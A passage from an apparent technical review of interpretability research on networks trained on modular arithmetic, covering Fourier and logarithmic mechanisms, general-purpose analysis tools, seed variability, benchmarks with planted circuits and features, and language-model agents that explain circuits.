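Nguyen reports no ablations or interchange interventions, so there is no direct evidence that the network's answers depend on these waves. They very likely do, given the ablations on addition networks and the equivalence of the two tasks. The name "Clock" has less support, because Nguyen describes the hidden layer with the Clock's identities but doesn't test them against the Pizza algorithm.

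In follow-up experiments, Nguyen found sparse logarithmic spectra for ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal, which is too strong because only about 80% of seeds for modulus 113 showed it.

### How much a wrong order hides

Nguyen compared two orderings in a trained network. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, added random orderings and followed 60 two-layer transformers through training, 20 each for the moduli 59, 97 and 113. For each hidden unit, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all inputs with the same answer. The score was the share of units that had the same strongest frequency, rescaled so that chance is about 0 and full agreement is 1.

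In all 60 networks, the score reached 0.5 first in logarithmic order. Part of this lead came from the fixed threshold, because even untrained networks scored higher in that order. Sivasankar therefore also required an equal rise above the untrained level. Logarithmic order still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each modulus.

The wrong orders delayed the signal but did not always remove it. In an artificial layer where every unit followed the same logarithmic wave, the score was 1.00 in logarithmic order and typically 0.35 in natural order. A researcher who used natural order might therefore conclude that structure forms later than it does.

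Choosing a wrong basis as a control also requires care. Sivasankar repeated the comparison on groups made of pairs of numbers, such as pairs modulo 5. The dataset's order for these pairs happened to be a good basis already, and an ideal layer scored 1.00 in it.

In the first version of the paper, Sivasankar claimed that this kind of agreement between units causes grokking, but withdrew the claim because the experiment behind it did not manipulate the agreement. The comparison between orders doesn't depend on the claim, since all the orders use the same activations.

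### Numbers without inverses

Logarithms work because every nonzero number has an inverse modulo a prime. When the modulus is composite, some nonzero numbers have no inverse. For example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12 modulo 15, so no later multiplication can recover which number was multiplied by 3. The nonzero numbers therefore don't form a group under multiplication, and group composition via representations, which scores a candidate c using its inverse, no longer applies directly.

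In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) propose that networks use "stratified" Fourier mechanisms, with a separate one for each region of numbers that share the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. Modulo 15, the numbers 3, 6, 9 and 12 form one region. Multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, so 6 is the region's identity. The local inverse of 12 is 3, because 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15.

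The network would first work out which region the product belongs to, then score each candidate c in that region by the character of a·b·c♯, where c♯ is the local inverse of c. For 4 × 3 and the candidate 12, a·b·c♯ is 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, which is again the local identity, so 12 gets the highest score.

Chen and colleagues tested this mainly on a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165 = 3 × 5 × 11. The eight divisors of 165 give eight regions. The smallest contains only 0, and the largest contains the 80 numbers that have ordinary inverses. Within each region, they reordered the embeddings by a version of the logarithm. In the largest region, eight of 79 frequencies then held 97% of the energy. One attention head followed the boundaries between regions, while the other three showed finer patterns within them.

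To test the scoring step, the researchers fitted the local characters to the network's logits, using only the key frequencies from the embeddings.

| Greatest common divisor of the answer and 165 | Candidates in the region | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 71.2% |
| 3 | 40 | 76.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 86.9% |
| 11 | 8 | 86.8% |
| 15 | 10 | 95.2% |
| 33 | 4 | 80.2% |
| 55 | 2 | 99.4% |

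The fit is worst in the two largest regions. The best figure, 99.4%, is the easiest to reach because it covers only two candidates, and the formula just has to predict which of them is ahead, by a roughly constant margin. For comparison, Chughtai and colleagues explained 95 to 98% of the logit variance in four networks that add modulo 113.

The fit compares only candidates within the correct region, so it doesn't test how the network rejects the answers outside it, of which there are 85 for a product with an ordinary inverse. The evidence that the network first selects a region comes from patterns in the attention head, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence is "only correlational". They also found that a fully connected network learned the task faster and performed equally well, so the task doesn't require attention to select a region.

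The theory covers only moduli that are not divisible by any square greater than 1, which make up about 61% of whole numbers. Modulo 4, for example, the number 2 forms a region by itself, but 2 × 2 = 0 lies outside it, so the region has no identity element.

### Swapping one component at a time

The eight regions differ in which of a number's remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11 are zero. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, these three remainders determine the number modulo 165, and multiplication acts on each of them separately. Chen and colleagues found signs of this structure in their network, where different regions reused the same frequencies for the remainders they shared.

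Zheng, Li and colleagues (*From Groups to Rings*, 2026) used interchange interventions to test such a division into components. They trained transformers on finite algebras, which are systems with both addition and multiplication. The Wedderburn–Artin theorem shows that many algebras split into independent components. A simple example is pairs of numbers modulo 5, multiplied position by position, where (2, 3) × (4, 1) = (3, 3) and (1, 2) × (2, 2) = (2, 4). If a network handles the positions separately, replacing the first component in the first calculation with the first component from the second should change the answer from (3, 3) to (2, 3).

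Across 11 commutative algebras, where the order of multiplication doesn't matter, every grokked network passed at least 97% of such tests. Six of these algebras contain nonzero elements with a power equal to zero, like 2 modulo 4, so the experiments include a kind of case that Chen and colleagues couldn't treat. When a network gave a wrong answer, the error stayed within components at 3.8 times the rate expected by chance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the independence is part of the network's structure and not merely a result of its accuracy. The match with the components emerged at the same time as grokking.

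This is much stronger evidence for separate components than the fitted logits are, but it doesn't show how a network computes each component, because a network with a small look-up table for each position would also pass.

The results were less uniform for groups where the order of multiplication matters, with the networks matching only some of the components. Zheng and colleagues report that these groups also needed larger networks. *Grokking Beyond Addition* likewise reports that small one-layer transformers memorised such groups without generalising. But its four groups have between 6 and 24 elements, so their tables have at most 576 entries, and too little training data could also have caused the failures.

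### Finding the basis unaided

In all these successes, the researchers knew the algebra of the task before they analyzed the network. Nguyen knew that logarithms turn products into sums, Chen and colleagues sorted the numbers by common divisors, and Zheng and colleagues took their components from a theorem. The results show that networks contain this structure, but not that an interpretability method would find it without this knowledge.

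Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, had fewer clues about what structure to look for. They trained a four-layer transformer to compute aᵇ modulo c, with c up to 100. Within 25 epochs, accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 rose together from 20% to 100%, which suggests that the network had learned something these multiples of 23 have in common. They then plotted the embeddings in two and three dimensions, coloured the numbers by parity, prime factors, number of divisors and several other properties, and found no clear structure. The embeddings may have had none, or it may have followed a property they did not try.

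For some tasks, the analyst can calculate the basis instead of having to know it in advance. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives it from the training data. For each value x of the first input, it builds a matrix that records which answer follows from each second input. For modular addition, each matrix shifts a list by x places, and the Fourier waves are the lists that every shift only multiplies by a constant. The same calculation for XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, gives patterns of 1 and −1 called the Hadamard basis. Neurons in a network trained on XOR concentrated on these patterns.

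For multiplication modulo a prime, calculating the eigenvectors shared by the matrices from the task's table should yield waves in the discrete logarithm, since multiplying by x shifts every logarithm by the same amount. But this calculation requires the table, and it can't fully separate the waves when the order of the inputs matters, because the matrices then don't share a complete set of eigenvectors.

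*Harmonics of Learning* (2023) proves that one can recover an unknown group's multiplication table from a network's weights. To find the product of g and h, one multiplies their weights and looks for the element whose weights are closest to the result. As *Math for AI safety* explains, the theorem concerns networks whose output stays the same when the group shifts their input. It doesn't cover a network that multiplies modulo 113, because shifting an input changes the answer.

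A network may not use waves even when the algebra suits them. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trained transformers on sequences in which the symbols stood for different group elements each time, so a fixed embedding could not store their positions on a circle. The transformers still reached nearly perfect accuracy, using methods such as copying earlier answers and ruling out impossible ones.

Modular multiplication would make a good blind test of an interpretability method. A researcher could list the numbers in natural or random order, withhold the logarithms, and check whether the method recovers an order in which a few waves describe the network. The look-up network that Morwani and colleagues constructed could serve as a control, because its weights are spread over all frequencies however the numbers are ordered. A method that reported a few key frequencies for that network would be wrong.

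## General-purpose tools tried on grokked networks

The researchers who found waves in multiplication networks knew which waves to look for. Many interpretability tools are designed for networks in general and assume no such knowledge. On modular arithmetic, researchers can compare such a tool's output with the waves, circles and cosets already found. Few published tests make that comparison in full, and some use the task only because it produces a sudden jump in accuracy.

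### Wiring that a person can read

Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes how a network trains so that its structure becomes visible. Every neuron gets a position in a plane, and the training loss gets an extra term,

λ · Σ (length of a connection × size of its weight), summed over all connections,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neurons that work together tend to end up near each other, and connections that contribute little shrink towards zero. Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, so the method also swaps neurons within a layer when this shortens the wiring. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

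The wiring diagram of the network that adds modulo 59 looked like a tree with three roots, one for each module described earlier. When Liu and colleagues plotted the embedding values that feed each module, they saw circles for two modules and a three-dimensional bow tie for the third. In ordinary networks, researchers usually find such circles with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions in which the data vary most. Here the circles lined up with single embedding coordinates, probably because the penalty also covered the embeddings.

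The method therefore recovered circles without a Fourier transform. The idea that the modules take a majority vote is less convincing. If three reliable modules voted, the network could lose one and still get most answers right, but removing any one module made this network fail on most inputs. The failures would be better explained if the network added together imprecise scores from the modules. The two remaining circles can give a wrong answer nearly the same score as the correct one, and small errors then determine which answer scores higher.

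Liu and colleagues also trained a network on S₄, the permutations of four objects, and only nine embedding neurons stayed active. They took this as exact agreement with representation theory, since S₄ has a representation made of 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries. The matching number is a coincidence, because one of the nine neurons holds the sign of the permutation, which no combination of those entries can produce, and that leaves eight neurons for nine entries. The neurons' values are more informative than their number, since all the neurons except the sign neuron followed subgroups or cosets, the pattern on which Stander and colleagues later built their account.

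The method trains a new network, so it can't explain an existing one. The penalty helps shape the structure that researchers then find in the new network.

### Directions that the next layer uses

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that chooses new coordinates for each layer of a trained network in two steps. First, it uses principal component analysis to remove directions in which the activations hardly vary, and rescales the rest to equal variance. Then, working backwards from the output, it calculates how strongly each direction affects the next layer, drops directions that have no effect, and rotates the others so that each interacts with as few directions in the next layer as possible.

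The second step matters because a network can contain a strong pattern that it hardly uses, such as the sixth frequency in the transformer that adds modulo 113. Principal component analysis alone would rank that frequency by its strength.

On a modular-addition transformer, the method found directions that mattered more to the computation than principal components did but were about as easy to interpret. It also did well on a small image classifier. On two small language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small, it brought no substantial improvement, and the interactions between features stayed dense.

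A likely reason is the method's main assumption, that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Modular addition, where the method succeeded, easily meets this condition, since ten directions among 512 hidden units carry almost everything that the transformer for modulus 113 needs. Language models may store many more features than they have dimensions, with only a few active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of this possibility and chose to test the simpler one.

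### The local learning coefficient

Another tool ignores features and measures the shape of the loss around a solution. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can give the same function. Take all weight settings near a solution whose loss is at most ε above the solution's loss, and call their volume V(ε). As ε approaches zero,

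V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c and m are constants. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

For a model with two weights, u and v, and loss u² + v², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of area πε. Dividing ε by 100 divides the area by 100, so λ = 1. If the loss is u² alone, v can take any value, and the low-loss region is a strip of width 2√ε. Dividing ε by 100 then makes the region only 10 times smaller, so λ = ½. If the loss is a sum of squares of d weights, λ = d/2. A small λ therefore means that many nearby settings work almost equally well.

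The theory connects this to grokking through a quantity called free energy. For n training examples, the free energy of a region around a solution is approximately nL + λ·log n, where L is the training loss and λ is the coefficient. Bayesian statistics assigns the most probability to the region with the lowest free energy. A memorising solution and a generalising one can both have almost no training loss, in which case the one with the smaller coefficient should be more probable. Grokking would then be a move from a larger coefficient to a smaller one.

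Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tested this on two-layer networks with 1,024 squaring units, trained to add modulo 53 with 100 different seeds. They estimated the coefficient from the training data alone. After the networks had memorised the training pairs, the coefficient rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs improved. A standard estimate of the loss's curvature followed almost the same course until grokking was over, so the coefficient added little as a detector of grokking. After that, the coefficient kept falling while the curvature rose.

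It also doesn't count frequencies. For a generic solution with K hidden units, Cullen and colleagues derived

λ = ½·K·(3p − 1).

Each unit has 3p weights, p for each of the two inputs and p for the output. The formula subtracts one because a unit's input weights can grow while its output weights shrink to compensate, leaving the function unchanged. The formula contains no frequencies. The trained networks' measured coefficients grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts.

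The coefficient's growth with width shows that it doesn't count frequencies, because there are only 26 frequencies modulo 53, however many units a network has. Growth with p alone wouldn't show this, since wide networks of this design tend to cover all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, a number that also grows linearly with p. A coefficient proportional to p would be an even worse count for the networks that McCracken and colleagues examined, where the number of frequencies grows only logarithmically.

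The formulas also fail to reproduce the fall in the coefficient. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, they give at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one, the opposite of the measured order. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the first covers only the output weights, with the hidden layer treated as frozen. The second would be lower if the network effectively used fewer distinct units, but it would have to use only about a third of them to reverse the order. The measured curves are therefore better evidence for the theory's account of grokking than the formulas are.

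The coefficient is also of little use for predicting when grokking will happen. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) trained 500 networks to add modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. The paper tested the hypothesis that the time from memorising to generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The data showed a slope but fitted the line poorly. The paper's definition and description of the change also have opposite signs, so the direction of the slope is hard to interpret.

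Lakkapragada also mentions a regression task on which a wide ReLU network, meant as the memorising solution, had a lower coefficient than a model built from the correct waves. So when two models have different architectures, the one with the lower coefficient isn't necessarily the more structured solution.

### Signals that come before generalisation

Sivasankar compared orderings of the numbers using the Frequency Synchronization Degree, a score based on how many hidden units share the same strongest frequency or representation. Unlike restricted and excluded loss, it requires only a suitable basis, not the network's key frequencies.

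The score often rose before the networks generalised, but this timing is weak evidence that it detected a forming circuit, because any quantity that changes while a network fits its training data will change before grokking. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set before it generalised, and on average memorisation came earlier than the rise in the score.

The time at which the score rose was also a poor predictor of when the network grokked. Across seeds, the correlation between the two times was only 0.18. In eight of nine tasks, the gap between them varied more than the grokking time itself, so knowing when the score rose would not have improved the prediction.

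One of Sivasankar's checks would be useful for other indicators too. It compared trained networks with untrained ones as well as with random noise. For S₅, the indicator's 95th percentile was 0.08 for noise but 0.40 for untrained networks, so comparing with noise alone would make ordinary starting weights look organised.

The other check exposed an error in the measure. Many representations come in mirror-image pairs that are always equally strong in a unit. An earlier version of the measure ranked the two members of a pair separately, so rounding errors decided which one a unit counted towards. For a group of 72 elements, a perfectly synchronised layer scored 0.52 instead of 1. When each pair was counted as one, the signal came before grokking in 17 of 20 runs, up from 6.

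The importance of the measured layer is also uncertain. In one earlier modular-addition network, removing that layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88 points. The synchronised units may therefore accompany the computation without performing most of it.

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, used modular arithmetic for a brief check alongside a study of much larger models. Their indicator describes the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches different directions. For singular values s₁, s₂, …, they calculate

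r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴.

Ten equal values give r = 10, and a single dominant value gives r close to 1. A rise in 1/r therefore means that a few directions are becoming dominant.

The check used 12 runs, with four seeds for each of three modular tasks. The researchers recorded when 1/r and accuracy had each completed 80% of their eventual change. The indicator, 1/r, reached that point a median of 360 updates before accuracy did (with an uncertainty range of 260 to 470). The lead was similar at 70% and 90%, although two runs never reached 90%.

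This supports the narrow claim that the weights concentrate before accuracy rises on these tasks. Sivasankar's result shows why the time of memorisation is needed for comparison. Checking whether the dominant directions are the network's key frequencies would make stronger use of the setting, because the ability to check this makes modular arithmetic more informative than other tasks with a sudden jump in accuracy.

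Shihab and colleagues also tested language models by removing the largest 1% of singular directions from selected layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing them only from the weights that determine where attention goes lowered the score on a set of mathematical word problems by 25.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random control. This shows that the directions matter in a trained language model. The 12 small runs concern the order of events during training, so neither result confirms the other. Shihab and colleagues treat the two as separate studies and draw no causal conclusion from that order.

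### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders are among the main tools for finding features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of directions from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with every zᵢ at least 0.

Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the zᵢ. The penalty favours sums with only a few active directions, and researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

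Such features usually combine many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to trace how one feature produces another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, addresses this problem with transcoders, which are trained to predict a layer's output from its input using sparse features. A transcoder can therefore be used in place of the layer's whole computation.

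Published tests of these tools on grokked networks are few. The most direct comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, who applied a sparse autoencoder to a network learning to add modulo 53. They calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and turned the shares into an effective number of features,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ).

Eight equally active features give F = 8. If one has 93% of the activation and the other seven have 1% each, F is about 1.5.

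The effective number fell sharply when the network generalised, and its correlation with the local learning coefficient was 0.908. Bereska and colleagues interpret the fall as a change from a memorised table to a compact rule, which is plausible. But the correlation doesn't show that the autoencoder found the network's frequencies, because the learning coefficient doesn't count frequencies. Two quantities that both fall during the same training run will often correlate strongly. The researchers caution that absolute counts depend on the size of the autoencoder and recommend comparing only counts made with the same settings.

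A circle is an awkward object for a method that looks for separate directions. A short calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows the difficulty. Suppose that points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that an idealised autoencoder describes them with eight directions, 45 degrees apart, only one of which is active at a time. No point is more than 22.5 degrees from the nearest direction. For a point at an angle δ from it, the best value of z is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin²δ. With h = π/8, the average error is

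½ − sin(2h)/(4h) ≈ 0.050.

The variance of the points is 1, so about 5% of it is unexplained. More directions reduce the error further:

| Directions, one active at a time | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% |
| 8 | 5.0% |
| 16 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% |

The autoencoder with eight directions has a low reconstruction error, and the one with 32 has a lower one, but they divide a single plane in the mechanism into eight and 32 features. At eight features per plane, a transformer with five key frequencies could appear to have 40 features instead of five planes.

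An autoencoder could also describe the circle exactly with four directions at right angles, up to two of them active at a time. The sum of the zᵢ would then average 1.27, compared with 0.97 for the eight directions, so a strong enough sparsity penalty favours the eight.

Each of the eight features would be easy to label, because with modulus 59 it would be active for seven or eight numbers that lie next to each other on the circle, which form an approximate coset. The labels would be true, but the list of features wouldn't show that they form a circle or that adding a number rotates it. Persistent homology, the shape-analysis method used on the modulo-59 networks, could detect the loop.

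No one appears to have published a test of a transcoder on a grokked network, and the ReLU layer would be a hard case. According to Yip and colleagues, about half of that layer's units at each frequency are active for any input. A transcoder that allows only a few active features could reproduce the layer's output well, but its calculation would be sparser than the network's.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer that is easier for these tools to analyze, because each layer adds up a few known vectors by design. A transcoder's features matched those vectors better than a sparse autoencoder's did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher. Both tools assume this kind of structure, so the result doesn't show how either would describe a circle.

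### How much a single run can show

Many of these results rest on one network or a handful of seeds, which can be risky because the delay between memorising and generalising can vary widely from seed to seed. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained the same two-layer network to add modulo 97 with five seeds, changing nothing else. In four runs, the delay was 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps. The fifth had not generalised after 400,000 steps. The average of the four delays, 72,000 steps, is not close to any of them. An indicator with a fixed lead of a few hundred steps would cover about ten times as large a share of the shortest delay as of the longest.

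Training settings can also reverse the result of a comparison. Manir and Rupa compared ReLU with GELU, a smoother alternative, in four-layer networks. With one combination of width, learning rate and weight decay, two of the five ReLU networks generalised and none of the five GELU networks did. With another combination, all ten generalised, and the GELU networks took less than a quarter as long to do so on average.

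Even the seed doesn't fully determine a run. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a tiny language model with 11,856 weights on arithmetic written as text, with moduli up to 10, and counted a run as successful if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen cases. Changing the number of CPU threads, which affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers and so the rounding, turned success into failure or the reverse for 49 of 300 seeds. Switching from a CPU to a GPU did the same for 19 of 100 seeds. The overall success rate didn't measurably change in either case.

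Further runs did not support three conclusions that single runs had suggested to Ootani: that the thread count controls grokking, that graphics processors suppress it, and that one task was too hard for the model. The model failed that task with all ten seeds when it trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, but it learned the task almost perfectly with 40%.

The model's embeddings, which have only 16 dimensions, didn't form the expected Fourier circle even when the model generalised, so a tool that found no circle there would be correct.

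### Grokked and steadily trained networks

Networks can also learn modular addition without grokking. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained fully connected ReLU networks to add modulo 113, changing only the size of the random starting weights and keeping the data, architecture and weight decay the same. Networks with large starting weights memorised first and generalised much later, whereas with small starting weights, accuracy on unseen pairs rose soon after accuracy on the training pairs.

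Manning-Coe and colleagues compared what the networks had learned by measuring how concentrated each hidden unit's weights were in the Fourier basis. A unit that uses a single wave scores 1, and one that uses equal amounts of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency scores ½. The average was 0.43 for the grokked networks and 0.53 for the steadily trained ones. The researchers conclude that both learn the same features.

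This is good evidence that both use units each tuned to one frequency, but weaker evidence that they share a mechanism, because the score doesn't show which frequencies a network uses or how its phases fit together.

When the researchers set the smallest weights to zero, some steadily trained networks could lose many more weights than grokked ones before their accuracy dropped. This advantage depended on the settings and disappeared when the researchers raised the batch size from 64 to 200. It also showed no relation to the local learning coefficient, although both might seem to measure how simple a network is.

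In the most extreme case, which combined small starting weights and stronger weight decay, the researchers could delete 95% of the weights with a 5% loss of accuracy. But the Fourier score of these networks was almost ten times lower, so the claim that the features are the same doesn't apply to them.

Within the usual range of settings, however, the waves evidently come from the task, not the long delay. Even in networks trained on the complete table, which can't grok because there are no unseen pairs, Morwani and colleagues found that units settle on single frequencies. A researcher testing whether a tool can recover waves can therefore use steadily trained networks, which are faster to produce. Grokking is needed only for testing tools meant to detect progress before accuracy improves.

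## Test networks with planted answers

Researchers can infer the wrong mechanism from a grokked network, as the disputes over modulo-59 transformers and permutation networks show. Alternatively, they can choose the answer first and build a network that contains it. Depending on the method, they can specify a whole program, the function of each component, or only a set of features.

### Programs compiled into weights

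*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. An instruction that changes each item separately becomes a hidden layer, and one that collects information from other positions becomes an attention head.

One of their programs computes the fraction of letters up to each position that are x. For the input x a c x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled transformer, a hidden layer marks each position with 1 if its letter is x and 0 otherwise. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position.

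The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the list of numbers that the transformer carries at each position. In this example the list has 14 entries: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the fraction. Whoever compiles the network therefore knows the whole mechanism, including where each intermediate value is stored.

Compiled transformers, however, look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and no two variables share a dimension. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the list into fewer dimensions, and left all other weights unchanged. Six dimensions were enough for the letter-counting program. With eight, the matrix kept the mark and the fraction and discarded the letters that don't affect the answer. Principal component analysis with eight dimensions did not select variables this way. This weakness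 is easy to spot because the program shows which variables matter.

Compressing a transformer built from a number-sorting program meant that researchers could no longer be certain how it worked, and that certainty had made it useful as a test. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, well short of 1. The original stores each number's target position as a single 1 in a list of zeros, while the compressed version seems to store it as one quantity. If researchers still graded interpretability tools against the program, they would mark down a tool that described the compressed transformer correctly.

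### Training a transformer to follow a plan

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, give up some of this certainty for realism. They start with a circuit, meaning the components that carry out a task and the connections between them, and assign each component's job to an attention head or hidden layer of a new transformer. To train the transformer, they make the same interchange intervention in the circuit and in the assigned part of the transformer, and the training loss penalises any difference between the two outputs.

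An older version of this method never tested the spare parts of a network, which have no assigned job. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2 and the assigned part does so, while two spare parts add x and −x. The spare contributions cancel, so the network passes every test of the assigned part. Yet replacing the value of one spare part changes the output. Gupta and colleagues found spare parts with considerable influence on the output in networks trained the older way. Their stricter version also swaps values in the spare parts and penalises any change in the answer. The 16 networks in their main evaluation passed every swap test on held-out inputs, for both assigned and spare parts.

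These swaps show which component carries which variable, at least for inputs like those in training, but not how the component computes it, because it can learn any weights that pass the swap tests. Spare parts can also add a constant, which swapping values between inputs would not reveal. When the researchers set spare parts to zero instead, the outputs did change. Gupta and colleagues concede that their circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

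The collection contains 86 networks, 85 of them derived from compiled programs. Their weights resemble those of normally trained networks much more closely than compiled weights do. Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare tools that search for circuits. One tool, ACDC, tests connections by intervening on them and discards those that barely affect the output. Another, subnetwork probing, learns which components it can switch off. The two had performed about equally well in an earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. On the planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

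Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, did poorly. This may partly be an artefact, because the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores. A variant that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good, but they tested only 16 networks, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence for that.

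### Activations with known features

Sparse autoencoders look for features rather than circuits, so they need a different kind of test. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations without a network. It represents 16,384 features as directions in a 768-dimensional space, so the features must overlap. Each sample is the sum of the directions of about 34 active features, each scaled by its strength. Some features can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and others tend to occur together.

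The benchmark's makers know each feature's direction and when it is active. But the data contain no computation, so there is no mechanism to find. Each feature is also a single direction, so the benchmark can't show how an autoencoder would handle the circles in a modular-addition network.

Even under these favourable conditions, no autoencoder recovered the features perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared each learned feature's activity with that of the closest true feature, using the F1 score, which is 1 when there are no false alarms and no misses. The best type of autoencoder scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the information was present in the activations. The comparison favours the classifiers, however, because the autoencoders had no labels and only 4,096 learned features for 16,384 true ones.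 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this shortage because autoencoders for language models have it too.

Another type, the Matching Pursuit autoencoder, picks its features one at a time, choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained. It reconstructed the activations better than any other type, so a researcher who measured only reconstruction error would have chosen it, but it was poor at finding the true features. When the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its features got worse.

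*Sparse Transformer* takes a middle course. It trains a five-layer language model on children's stories and allows only eight of the 8,192 hidden units in each layer to be active at a time. Even the transcoder, the better tool in the comparison described earlier, was far from recovering the true output vectors exactly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.709. The researchers had also given both tools the correct number of features and the correct number active at once, which nobody would know for an ordinary language model.

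### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes the weights as a sum of simple components, and any one input should need only a few of them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attribution-based version, which uses gradients to estimate which components matter for an input. It then trains the components so that the few that matter most reproduce the network's output on their own.

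One test network compresses five features into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, so the method should find one component per column. The components it found had an average cosine similarity to those columns of 0.998, and 0.996 in a larger version with 40 features in ten dimensions. They were about 11% too short in the small network and about 6% too short in the larger one.

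*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates with random ablation. Small auxiliary networks predict how much each component matters for an input. Training shrinks the unimportant components by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same. On the same two networks, the directions matched to three decimal places and the lengths were within about 1%. The method also worked on networks where the older one had failed, including a three-layer network that computes 102 functions with 51 hidden units.

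In another test, the correct answer was itself unclear. A network with 50 hidden units had learned to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs. Both methods split the weights leading into the hidden units into 100 components, one per input. For the weights leading out, the attribution-based method also found about 100 components, while the stochastic method found a single component that acts on 50 dimensions at once. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were originally unsure which answer was right, but they now favour the single component because it reproduces the network's computations more cleanly.

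The number of components also depended on the penalty for using them. With a stronger penalty, the stochastic method split the outgoing weights into roughly one piece per input as well, but reconstruction got worse. The worse reconstruction supports treating the outgoing weights as a single component, but that answer wasn't planted. The researchers specified the task and the architecture, and ordinary training produced the weights, as in a grokked network.

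### Agents that explain circuits

Language-model agents can now run interpretability experiments, and their explanations need checking too. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built AgenticInterpBench from 84 of the InterpBench circuits. They labelled 163 components by tracing each one back to its circuit's program. An agent receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs. It must assign each component to one of five categories, describe the component's role in words, and state the whole network's task.

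Their own agent observes a component, proposes a role and tests the proposal with an intervention. They ran it with four language models:

| Model | Correct category | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

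An agent that always answered with the most common category would get 44%, so the category scores overstate how well the agents did. Stronger models have appeared since, so the pattern of failures is more informative than the scores. The three proprietary models almost always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they often failed to test those roles properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code crashed. Claude's tests were less likely to show whether a proposed role was right, though its code nearly always ran.

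Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the task about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did with the same language model. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in another 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network in the other four. An agent can therefore score well on identifying the task without learning anything about the mechanism.

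### Explanations from memory

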